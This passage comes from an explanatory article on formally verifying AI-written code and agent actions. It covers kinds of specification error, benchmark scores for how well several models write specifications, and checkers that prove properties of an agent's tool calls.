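| The list need not be sorted | Precondition too weak | A correct program that relies on the order can't be verified |
| The result must be a position in the list | Postcondition too strong | The verifier rejects the correct answer −1 |
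| Any position of the number will do | Postcondition too weak | The verifier accepts a program that returns a later position |

The specification that let the clinic's function return 0 made the last kind of mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete inputs and outputs, then ran it on tests for all four mistakes. Many of the tests came from a programming competition in which participants try to break each other's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8% of the 581 problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored lower, at 21.5% to 25.5%, often because their specifications did not compile. The limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem may have lowered some agents' scores, and newer models have since appeared.

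GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had checked only that a specification accepts valid inputs and correct answers. Many of its specifications were therefore too weak in some respect, and such tests would not have revealed this.

The difficulty of the problems explains only a small part of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

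A model may also copy a fault from the code into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for C programs and finds that the verifier sometimes accepted an incorrect program because the specification was wrong too. More than half of these specifications were wrong because the faulty code had misled the model, rather than because they were merely too weak. For GPT-5.5, the share was 82%. This is a good reason to write specifications, like tests, from the task before the model has seen any code.

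### Environments without a formal model

Proof works best when the code's behaviour depends only on its inputs and on functions with known contracts. Nobody has a complete specification of how a live website's pages will behave.

The approach that Protogeros and colleagues used for networks might help, since an agent could build a model of a website from its runs and correct the model after every wrong prediction. But the researchers could run an emulated network in any configuration they liked, whereas an agent can't make a real shop run out of stock to see what the checkout page does. Its model would therefore be based only on the situations it happened to meet. A proof that used this model would also apply to the site only until its next redesign.

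An agent can still prove properties of its own actions. The τ²-bench experiment did this with a checker that examines each proposed tool call and the record of earlier calls, so it needs no model of the customer or the airline. A verifier could similarly prove that the online shop's checkout skill never places an order before the user has confirmed the cart's contents, but not that the page will have an order button or that the item will still be in stock. The proof would have to state those conditions as assumptions, which at least makes them explicit, and the skill would have to test them each time it runs.
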